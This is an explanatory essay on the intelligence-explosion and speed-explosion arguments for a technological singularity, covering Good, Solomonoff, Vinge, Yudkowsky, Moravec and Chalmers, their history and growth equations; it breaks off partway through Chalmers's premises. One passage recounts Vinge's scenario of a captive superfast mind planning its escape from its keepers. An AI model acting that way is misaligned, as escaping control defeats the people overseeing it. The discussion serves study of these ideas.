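# Intelligence explosion and speed explosion: two arguments for a technological singularity, and whether either holds without physical limits

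## What are the two arguments, and where do they come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology, driven by intelligent machines, advances too fast for human life to carry on as before. There are two arguments for it. The first is that if people build a machine cleverer than themselves, that machine can build one cleverer still, and so on. This process is usually called an *intelligence explosion*. The second is that if artificial researchers run on the computers they improve, each improvement brings the next one sooner. This is usually called a *speed explosion*. Popular accounts often blend the two, but they need different assumptions and lead to different results.

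### The arguments step by step

The intelligence explosion argument begins with people building a machine that is better than any human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine can design something better than anything people could have designed. Since people designed the machine, it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and as long as each machine does what it is able to do, the sequence continues until human intelligence is far behind. Each round is a generation. The steps leave open how long a generation takes and how much more intelligent each machine is than its maker.

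A speed explosion does not require greater-than-human intelligence. Suppose computers double in speed every two years because engineers need two years of work to produce the next design. If AI programs of ordinary human ability replace the engineers and run on the latest computers, the first doubling still takes two years. The programs then move to the new machines and work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, approaches four years but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit within four years, and the computers would exceed any given speed in that time.

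It matters a great deal that the researchers run on the computers rather than just use them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that engineers at Intel, the chip maker, already had computers on their desks. Yudkowsky guessed, without inside knowledge, that giving them computers from ten years in the future would shorten an eighteen-month doubling time by a month or so. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, the same upgrade would speed up everything they did.

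### Where the ideas come from

The word "singularity" predates both arguments. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function breaks down, often by going to infinity. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Writers often credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam did not record which of them used the word, and his sentence does not mention thinking machines.

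The arguments appear in the work of I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

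The widely quoted version is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of that kind, he argued, so the machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

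Good set no timetable for the runaway itself, but Solomonoff (1985) did in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the field, supposed that the cost of computing falls faster as the community of computer scientists grows, and that money buys more artificial members of that community as the cost falls. The equations for this loop reach infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff took as a sign that they fail before that date. Later writers treat this essay as the origin of the speed explosion, although its feedback loop increases the *size* of the artificial community and doesn't require any member to think faster.

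The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity." His essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) centers on the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any route, including computers, networks, links between brains and machines, and biology. Vinge expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. He also distinguished a mind that only thinks faster than a human ("weak superhumanity") from one of a higher kind ("strong superhumanity"), and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

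Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* stated the speed argument in a few lines, with the same sequence of two years, one year, six months. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named the speed explosion and set it beside Good's argument. Chalmers called the two logically independent, meaning that either could in principle happen alone. They can also work together. Suppose that two years of a machine's own working time are always enough to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, speed has risen about a thousandfold and intelligence by a factor of only 2.6. But because each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years, so intelligence also passes every finite level within that time.

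### What "singularity" means

By 2010 "singularity" had several meanings, and Chalmers distinguished three. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers regards as the core one, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's loop, whether or not anything speeds up or becomes infinite. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Mathematically, a strict singularity requires only that one quantity, such as speed or intelligence, grow past every finite value before a fixed date.

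Good's loop supports the moderate sense more or less by definition, but it does not by itself reach the strict one. If each generation took a year and was 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow without limit but still be finite on every date. The speed explosion does reach the strict sense, but only for speed. It does not support the moderate sense, because Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. Either process would satisfy the loose sense, as would many less dramatic futures.

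Even careful authors blur these meanings slightly. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a *rapid* increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. The steps in Good's argument don't specify how fast intelligence increases, so "rapid" needs a separate argument.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky had already sorted the people who used the word into three schools:

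- **Accelerating change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself and so speeds up, and in the strong version it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
- **Event horizon**, Vinge's school. Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction, and in the strong version wholly unpredictable, since one would have to be as smart as they are to foresee what they would do.
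- **Intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky. Smarter minds make still smarter minds, and in the strong version the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky thinks the modest versions of these schools support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve of chip improvement smoothly to 2099 cannot also believe that progress will become unpredictable or suddenly speed up once machines outthink people. The speed explosion has no school of its own, but combines the regular doublings of accelerating change with a feedback loop like Good's, which makes the doublings come faster. Even in its strong form, the intelligence explosion school claims only finite growth, in which minds become vastly more powerful than ours before reaching physical limits.

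### Two clocks, and two ways to be fast

The speed explosion argument requires two measures of time. Calendar time is what an outside clock measures; Chalmers calls it "objective" and Yudkowsky "sidereal". Subjective time is measured by how much thinking a mind does, so a mind running twice as fast as a human lives two subjective years in one calendar year. Vinge imagines a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. It could spend a subjective year planning its escape in about half a minute of calendar time.

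In a speed explosion, each doubling of speed takes the researchers two years of work by their own clock, and the doublings never end. To an outside observer, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many occur before the end of year four.

Computers can be fast in two ways as well. Serial speed is how fast a computer carries out steps that must follow one another. Throughput is how many operations it carries out per second in total, including those done in parallel. One processor that performs a million steps a second has the same throughput as a bank of a thousand processors that each perform a thousand steps a second. But if a calculation has a million steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the single processor finishes in a second, while the bank takes almost seventeen minutes because only one of its processors can work at a time.

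For a mind running as software, greater serial speed shortens the calendar time that a chain of thought takes. Extra throughput also helps if the computer has been working through the parallel parts of the mind one at a time, but only until those parts all run at once. Beyond that point, more throughput lets the computer run more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his terms for the two results. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, while a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that divides into parts. Yudkowsky doubts that more minds can substitute for more serial thinking, arguing that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred researchers do in a century. Solomonoff's growing community relies on throughput, and the two-years-then-one-year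 series relies on serial speed.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time and remains finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) compares exponential and hyperbolic growth. If N is the quantity and t is time, growth is exponential when dN/dt = N/T, where T is a constant, so doubling N doubles the amount added per year. Growth is hyperbolic when dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant, so doubling N quadruples the amount added per year. The solution of the hyperbolic equation is N = C/(t_s − t), which grows without limit as t approaches the date t_s. The speed explosion described above fits this solution at the moment of each doubling, when speed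 is exactly 4/(4 − t), with t in calendar years and a starting speed of 1.

| Calendar years elapsed | Exponential: speed doubles every 2 calendar years | Hyperbolic: speed doubles every 2 subjective years | Subjective years lived by the hyperbolic researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 8 |
| 3.996 | 4.0 | 1,024 | 20 |
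| 4 | 4 | no finite value | no finite value |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | – |

The columns agree at the end of year two, so an observer timing the growth could not tell which process was under way. At the end of year four, one column no longer has a finite value.

A hyperbola can fit past data very well and still give wrong predictions. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Using newer data, Yakovenko finds that population followed a hyperbola from about 1700 to 2000 that would reach infinity in 2030, but then departed from it towards a peak of a little over eight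 billion people.

So far, something has always slowed this kind of growth. Chalmers accepts that the same would happen with machines, because relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy, would stop either explosion from continuing forever. But Chalmers thinks that speed and intelligence might both reach the physical limits, and that the human brain is probably nowhere near them. If so, some of the conclusions people draw from the two arguments would fail because they depend on there being no limits, while others would barely be affected.

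## What did Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" argue?

The essay grew out of a dispute about intelligence rather than speed. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, was posting on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to transform humanity through technology. He argued that smarter beings are better at inventing still smarter ones, so "everything goes to infinity". The economist Robin Hanson replied that the outcome depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If it gets harder fast enough, each improvement will take longer than the last, even though smarter beings are making it.

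On 16 November Yudkowsky (1996) replied with the speed argument. He argued that computing power doubles every two years until the computers doing the research match human researchers, then every two subjective years, and so goes to infinity four years after that match. To stay ahead of any task, however steeply its difficulty rises, he wrote, "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but Yudkowsky used the name loosely for the growth of computing power.

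This doesn't fully answer Hanson's objection. Researchers with unlimited computing power could finish any finite calculation, but to get it they would first have to keep doubling the speed of their computers, and that might get harder too.

Two days later, in his announcement to the list (1996), Yudkowsky described the finished essay quite differently. He said it tried to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity is futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. He did not mention computing speed there. Yudkowsky kept revising the essay until 2001, when he published *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*.

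### The opening, line by line

The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) quoted the later version of the opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In it, Yudkowsky asks what happens to a two-year doubling time when AIs do the research, and answers with three sentences that differ only at the end.

Yudkowsky starts with "Computing speed doubles every two years." This describes a trend in calendar time and doesn't mention the engineers who produce it. Even if the trend continued forever, computing speed would be finite on every date.

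Then he changes the ending to "every two years of work". This assumes that work causes each doubling and that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which the trend alone can't establish. If the industry had hired twice as many engineers for each new doubling, speed would still have doubled every two calendar years, but each doubling would have taken twice as much work as the last.

Finally he writes "every two subjective years of work", which measures the two years by the worker's own clock. For human engineers this changes nothing, because their subjective time and calendar time are the same. The doublings seen by 1996 therefore fit the second and third sentences equally well, and could not show whether Yudkowsky was right to add "subjective". The argument depends on that word, because the two sentences give different results only when the workers themselves can speed up, and then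 only the third leads to infinity. The word also implies that the workers spend the whole two years thinking. But an engineer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the factory to make a test chip, unless something speeds up the factory as well.

The rest of the opening lists the intervals, each half as long as the last, from two years down to 1.5 months, followed by the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky gives no formula for the intervals.

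*Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998) quotes an earlier version of the essay, in which Yudkowsky first adds up all the computing power on the planet, counting human brains. At the old rate of progress, computers match a human around 2035, and ten years later humans are a negligible part of the total. Yudkowsky calls this projection very pessimistic because computers get faster through the work of researchers, not through some physical law, and some of the researchers will now be computers. The intervals between improvements then shrink, and computing power becomes infinite. He calls even this "fairly pessimistic", because only speed has improved, and asks what would happen if the quality of thought improved too.

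### Faster minds and smarter minds

Yudkowsky tried to define better thinking. In a December post, he quoted the essay's definition of smartness as the measure of what you find obvious, what you find obvious in retrospect, what you can invent, and what you can comprehend (Yudkowsky, 1996). He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Similarly, many people can follow a proof that they could not have found.

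On this definition, a mind gets smarter when ideas that were hard for it become easier. In what Yudkowsky called a Perceptual Transcend, everything a mind could previously invent becomes obvious, and everything it could previously comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect. Ideas that one generation had to assemble from parts become basic parts of the next generation's thinking. Learning to read is a small example. A child spells out a word letter by letter, while an adult recognizes it at a glance. After a full Perceptual Transcend, a mind would take in the whole of human knowledge the way we take in a picture.

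In the same post he suggested that enough computing power could bring this about by automating what had previously taken thought. He left open whether such a mind would also have thoughts of a new kind. Human brains could only simulate it, through "billions of years of labor". His account therefore connects speed and smartness, but the connection is a conjecture about how minds work, and he admitted inventing the Perceptual Transcend in "maybe thirty seconds". Hanson (1996) had already disputed the link in his answer to the doubling argument, writing, "Computer power does not equal smartness."

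### Objections, and what Yudkowsky conceded

Other members of the list disputed the premise that computer power was doubling. Eugene Leitl (1996) wrote that progress was uneven and already leveling off, and that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. He expected computer power to jump when massively parallel machines became common, then stop growing at the limits of chip-making until nanotechnology arrived. Leitl was wrong about the leveling off, since computers became many thousands of times faster over the next twenty-five years. But much of that gain came from parallel machines, which add throughput rather than serial speed, and the essay's argument depends on serial speed.

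Yudkowsky did not defend the doubling argument for long. In *Nanotechnology*, a letter of 28 November to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, Yudkowsky (1996) set out the argument in numbered steps and then called it "totally implausible". He said it was too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. Within days he told the list that the argument was the easiest one to understand and an "attention-catcher". A member who signed as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) warned him that this could backfire, because the people most worth reaching were also the most likely to examine the claim, and they would discount everything else if they found it silly.

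Hanson made the most detailed criticism in September 1998, during a debate on the list about Vinge's ideas in which Vinge took part (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson took Yudkowsky to be assuming that the pace of hardware progress is proportional to the computing power, human or artificial, devoted to it. He argued that this assumption fails if it counts all human brains, because the population grew for centuries while computers did not improve at all. If it counts only people who work on hardware, he said, their numbers had grown over half a century without a matching rise in the pace, although he had no figures and asked the list for some. He added that no one would expect doubling the number of researchers to double the pace next year.

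That last point is weaker than it looks, because it concerns adding researchers, while Yudkowsky's AIs are the same researchers working twice as fast, and a team can gain more from speed than from size. The growing workforce is a stronger objection. If keeping up the same pace required ever more people, then each doubling took more work than the one before, and computing speed was not doubling "every two years of work".

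Yudkowsky (1998) answered within hours and conceded most of the argument. He wrote that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a technical argument. He said recursive Moore's law was not plausible as a scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of human engineers. His main objection was that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. He kept a "least-case argument" that once technology can improve the minds that produce it, progress no longer runs at a human pace. Hanson (1998) replied that the passage was still by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's site.

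The quoted passages from the essay set no physical limit on computing, and Yudkowsky had rejected the idea of one in October 1997, a year before this exchange with Hanson. In a discussion titled *Constraints on the "singularity"*, someone asked how much computing physics allows in a given volume, considering the speed of light and the density at which matter collapses into a black hole. Yudkowsky challenged readers to find any physical constraint on superintelligences that he could not refute, and proposed packing in more computers using negative matter. Nobody has observed negative matter, so his answer showed only that the limit depends on physics as we know it.

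### The date of 2021

The later version of the opening also includes a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that, based on the speed of computers at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021".

The quoted lines do not include the numbers, but those in his 1996 letter lead to the same year. There he put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers at the time. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years at eighteen months each, from late 1996 to late 2021. On this reading, computers match the brain in 2021, and infinity comes later. The letter allows three more years for the shrinking intervals and puts the singularity at about 2025.

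The date is sensitive to the inputs. With two-year doublings, the same gap would close in 2030.

The hardware arrived early, in 2018, when the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 operations per second. But in 2021 no program could do the job of a chip engineer, and the doubling time did not start to shrink. The forecast failed because a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program to do what a brain does, and the essay's calculation allows no time for writing one. Yudkowsky had recognized in 1998 that this would take separate work. He thought that, given a brain's worth of computing power and a second Manhattan Project, he could build a mind of more than human ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

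By December 2021 Yudkowsky was criticizing this way of setting dates. The wiki page *Moore's Law* recounts his objection to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had also assumed that AI would need as much processing power as the brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expected them to use computation very differently too.

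The failed forecast counts only against the brain comparison. The conditional part of the argument has no date. It concerns what happens once AI researchers match human ones and run on the computers they improve. No such researchers existed in 2021, so that year could not test it.

### From hardware to intelligence

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky described a different feedback loop. He separated three quantities: an AI's intelligence, the computing power available to it, and the efficiency with which its program uses that power. A more intelligent AI can rewrite its own code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. Computing power is fixed or capped at first, and rises sharply only once the AI is intelligent enough to advance technology. The hardware loop that opened the 1996 essay now comes late in the process, after the AI has improved its own software.

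He also no longer took the outcome for granted. If each gain in intelligence yields too small a gain in efficiency, the AI gets stuck, possibly at the human level. He guessed that it would get stuck somewhere below that level and then shoot past it. He wrote that, depending on whom one asks, the growth then continues forever, reaches infinity in a finite time, or dies out unimaginably far above human intelligence.

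Ten years later he treated Moore's law as irrelevant. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he guessed that much worse or much better computers would barely change how fast Intel's engineers worked, because computing was not, as far as he knew, what held them back. That makes the record of human engineers using ever faster computers poor evidence for the 1996 loop, but it doesn't refute the loop, in which the engineers are programs. He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete, which includes every version of the essay, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he wrote that he can't stand reading his old writing. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz listed "Staring into the Singularity" among five links that had shaped how he thinks.

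In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky distinguished Good's thesis from theories of faster economic or technological growth, and complained that hardly anyone had tried to treat it formally. He now thought the key issue was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Hanson had asked him a similar question in November 1996, and Yudkowsky had responded by changing the subject to speed.

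## How could computers reach infinite speed in a finite time?

In Yudkowsky's speed argument, infinitely many doublings of computer speed fit into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the AI researchers two subjective years, that they move to each new computer as soon as they finish designing it and speed up in proportion, and that every part of the job speeds up with them.

### The four-year series

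After n doublings, the researchers run 2^n times as fast as at the start, so they do two years of work in 2/2^n calendar years.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | When it ends | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | year 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | year 3 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | year 3.5 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | year 3.75 | 16 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours before the end of year 4 | 1,024 |
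| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before the end of year 4 | about 1 million |
| 30th | 0.12 seconds | 0.12 seconds before the end of year 4 | about 1 billion |

The first doubling takes two years, leaving two before the end of year four. The second takes one year and leaves one. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so there is always time for another. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2^n years have passed.

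Intervals can keep shrinking without adding up to a finite time. Suppose that each generation of computers still takes two years of subjective work, but the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast as the first, and so on. The intervals are then 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months, and so on. The first two match Yudkowsky's, but the sum of this series has no upper limit. After 20 calendar years there have been about 12,000 generations, and the computers are about 12,000 times as fast as at the start, which is still a finite speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many intervals fit into a finite time the "Zeno condition". A loop can't meet this condition if its rounds can't get shorter than some fixed length.

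### A smooth version

In the series, the researchers gain nothing from a new design until it is complete. Yudkowsky removed the steps in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Let s be the speed of computers and y the total subjective time that researchers have spent on improving them. Yudkowsky assumes that

s = e^y,

so each unit of work multiplies speed by e, or about 2.7. If speed doubles with every two years of work, one unit is about 2.9 years.

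For human engineers, y is simply calendar time t, and the formula gives the familiar exponential s = e^t. Researchers who run on their own chips live through subjective time at the rate s, so for them

dy/dt = s = e^y.

To solve this, put everything that involves y on one side, e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrate. The result is e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Hence

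y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t).

If work starts at t = 0 with y = 0, then C = 1. As t approaches 1, the speed passes every finite value.

With two-year doublings, speed becomes infinite after about 2.9 calendar years if it grows smoothly, compared with four if it grows in steps. Smooth growth is faster because the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately, so even their first doubling takes less than a year and a half.

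To get this equation, Yudkowsky had to assume that the whole economy ran on the chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. He also assumed that the researchers had robotic hands and sensors that sped up along with their minds, and that their minds did not yet run fully in parallel, so chips with more parallel processors would still make them think faster. He called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and meant it only to show how strong the feedback would be. If these researchers got chips from six doublings in the future, their progress would at once become 64 times faster by the calendar, though they might notice only that the planets moved more slowly across the sky.

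Nine years earlier, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote V for computer speed and W for "world knowledge", and set V = e^W. He reasoned that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, and a better circuit might double the number of components on a chip, so the two together make the task four times as fast. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V = e^W, which is the same as Yudkowsky's equation.

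Moravec then added human researchers, who go on working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V.

The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0, with earlier dates negative. If the old trend doubled speed every two years, then almost nine years before the infinity, computers are only 5% faster than that trend would have made them. They are 58% faster about three years before it, and they contribute as much as people do exactly two years before it. Someone who watched only computer speeds would therefore have little warning until the last few years.

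### A test for any rate of progress

Both equations assume that speed grows exponentially with work, but other rules are possible. Let R(y) be the speed that researchers reach after y units of work, whatever the rule. At that speed, a small further piece of work dy takes dy/R(y) of calendar time. The calendar time for an unlimited amount of work is the sum of all these pieces:

T = ∫ dy/R(y), taken from the start of the work to infinity.

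If this integral converges, meaning it has a finite value, computers reach infinite speed at date T. Otherwise, their speed is finite on every date. Ord calls convergence the "blow-up condition" and adds that R must stay above zero or the work would stop.

Here is the test applied to four rules, each with a starting speed of 1:

| Speed after work y | Value of the integral | Speed at calendar time t | Infinite speed? |
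|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: e^y | 1 | 1/(1 − t) | Yes, at t = 1 |
| Quadratic: (1 + y)² | 1 | 1/(1 − t)² | Yes, at t = 1 |
| Linear: 1 + y | no finite value | e^t | No |
| Square root: √(1 + y) | no finite value | 1 + t/2 | No |

Under the linear rule, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, which exactly cancels the researchers' higher speed, so their speed grows exponentially over calendar time. Under the quadratic rule, the work per doubling grows more slowly than the speed, and the intervals still shrink fast enough for the speed to become infinite in a finite time. Researchers under the quadratic rule are faster than those under the exponential rule at every time between the start and the point of infinite speed. At t = ½, for example, they work at four times the starting speed, compared with twice under the exponential rule. This is because (1 + y)² is larger than e^y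 in the early stages, when the researchers are still slow and each unit of work takes the most calendar time.

A temporary pause in chip improvement would delay infinite speed but not prevent it, because the pause adds only a finite amount to the integral. Yudkowsky imagined that chips stop improving in 2020 and that engineers need ten years of work to find a way forward. If the engineers already run 64 times as fast as humans, that work takes about eight weeks of calendar time. If R levels off permanently, however, the integral has no finite value and the speed never becomes infinite.

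In 1999 Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker rules and was surprised that most of them still gave infinite speed in a finite time. This happened even when he replaced W in the exponent with its fourth root, but not when he used V = W.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) considers what happens when speed is y raised to a power p, starting from y = 1. Speed becomes infinite at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 1 for p = 2, t = 10 for p = 1.1, and t = 100 for p = 1.01. The infinity comes later as p approaches 1 and disappears only when p reaches 1. Speed growing slightly faster than in proportion to the work done would therefore be enough for a speed explosion, even if Moore's law didn't stay exponential.

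Some rules fall between these two cases. If the speed is y(1 + ln y), the total work done by time t is e^(e^t − 1), which is always finite. If the speed is y(1 + ln y)², the work becomes infinite at t = 1. Under the first of these rules, the work done exceeds 10^64 units by t = 5, compared with 148 under the rule R = y. For anyone living through the process, the difference between growth this fast and infinite growth might not matter much. Ord considers this middle zone narrow as long as improvement is continuous.

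### Solomonoff's growing community

Solomonoff's model of 1985 also reaches infinity at a finite date, but through the number of researchers rather than their speed. It has four symbols besides the time t in years:

- c is the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members. At the start, c = 1.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. At the start, x = 1.
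- R is now the yearly spending on AI computers, and has nothing to do with the R(y) of the test. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.
- A is a constant that sets how quickly research makes computing cheaper.

The two equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In the first, the community grows each year by the amount of money spent times what each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the community's size, with A as the constant of proportionality. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost every four years, as he thought the real one was doing. This gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years.

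To combine the equations, differentiate the first, which gives d²c/dt² = R dx/dt. By the second equation, dx/dt = Acx, so the right-hand side becomes Ac × Rx, or Ac × dc/dt. That is exactly the rate of change of Ac²/2. So dc/dt and Ac²/2 can differ only by a constant, and the starting values c = 1 and dc/dt = R settle what it is:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, its growth depends on c², so it is hyperbolic. The integral test, with c in place of y, shows that c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R, however small.

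| R | Solomonoff's date for the infinity (years) | Date by exact integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff's dates are all late by about a tenth of a year. He did not explain how he calculated them, but this kind of error is typical when a computer solves an equation in short steps, using the growth rate from the start of each step. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) repeats the three figures unchanged. The error is harmless. The table shows that the date depends little on money, since cutting the budget to a hundredth delays infinite speed by less than seventeen years.

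Solomonoff also gave the model calendar dates. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would reduce this to about $100 million in 2025, which he took as t = 0. Spending $10 million a year then corresponds to R = 0.1, and the model reaches infinity in about 2036. As Sandberg points out, the model implicitly starts when machines reach nearly human ability, so cheap hardware alone would not start it. Solomonoff had no firm date for machines reaching that level. He thought that a general theory of problem solving, which he saw as the main obstacle, could take anywhere from one to fifty years.

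In this example the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in 9.8 years and grows a hundredfold in 10.9 years. At that last point, about six weeks before the infinity, the cost of computing is halving every two weeks.

### More researchers or faster ones?

Only the number of researchers grows in these equations, but Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, and mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff "also discusses" what might be called a population explosion. Ord credits Solomonoff with the four-year series. The confusion is understandable, because Solomonoff does describe a halving time that drops from four years to two, but he attributes the drop to the artificial community having become as large as the human one.

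Solomonoff's second equation assumes that twice as many researchers make computing cheaper twice as fast, and Hanson objected to much the same assumption in 1998. But a weaker assumption still leads to infinity in a finite time. If progress grows only with the square root of the community's size, doubling the number of researchers speeds it up by about 41%, and growth depends on c to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The integral still converges, and for R = 0.1 the infinity comes after about 18 years instead of 11. Poor teamwork alone would therefore only delay the infinity. Preventing it would take something else, such as research that gets harder as it advances.

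Solomonoff believed that artificial researchers could avoid much of this loss by merging. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that multiplying a single machine's capacity by n would raise its scientific output by much more than n. Human scientists can share very little through speech, while the parts of one large machine could rapidly access everything in the others. He wrote that it was better to have "two experts in the same head than two in the same room". He therefore thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, by a factor of at least three to ten. But he thought he might also have underestimated the cost of brain-like hardware by a factor of three to ten, which would partly cancel the first correction.

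### When the equations fail

Solomonoff took the infinity as a warning that his equations would break down near it. He thought their weak part was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but expecting others after those was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

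Some economists reject any growth equation that leads to infinite knowledge in a finite time. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a simplified model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, and physicists take these to mark where the theories stop applying. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. If the model reaches infinity at some date, that suggests growth will change character around then, or that some factor missing from the model will take over.

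Ord makes a similar point and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola can fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of speeds. If the four-year series held through its twentieth doubling, it would fail only in the last two minutes, and computers would already be a million times as fast as at the start.

But a model can also fail well before it reaches infinity. Solomonoff thought it "very likely" that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. In his equations, that growth requires a dollar to buy almost 9,000 times as much computing as at the start, and about 99% of that gain comes in the final year.

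## How does the intelligence explosion argument work?

Good put his argument into a few sentences. Chalmers turned it into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He begins by defining three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

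The premises then run as follows:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
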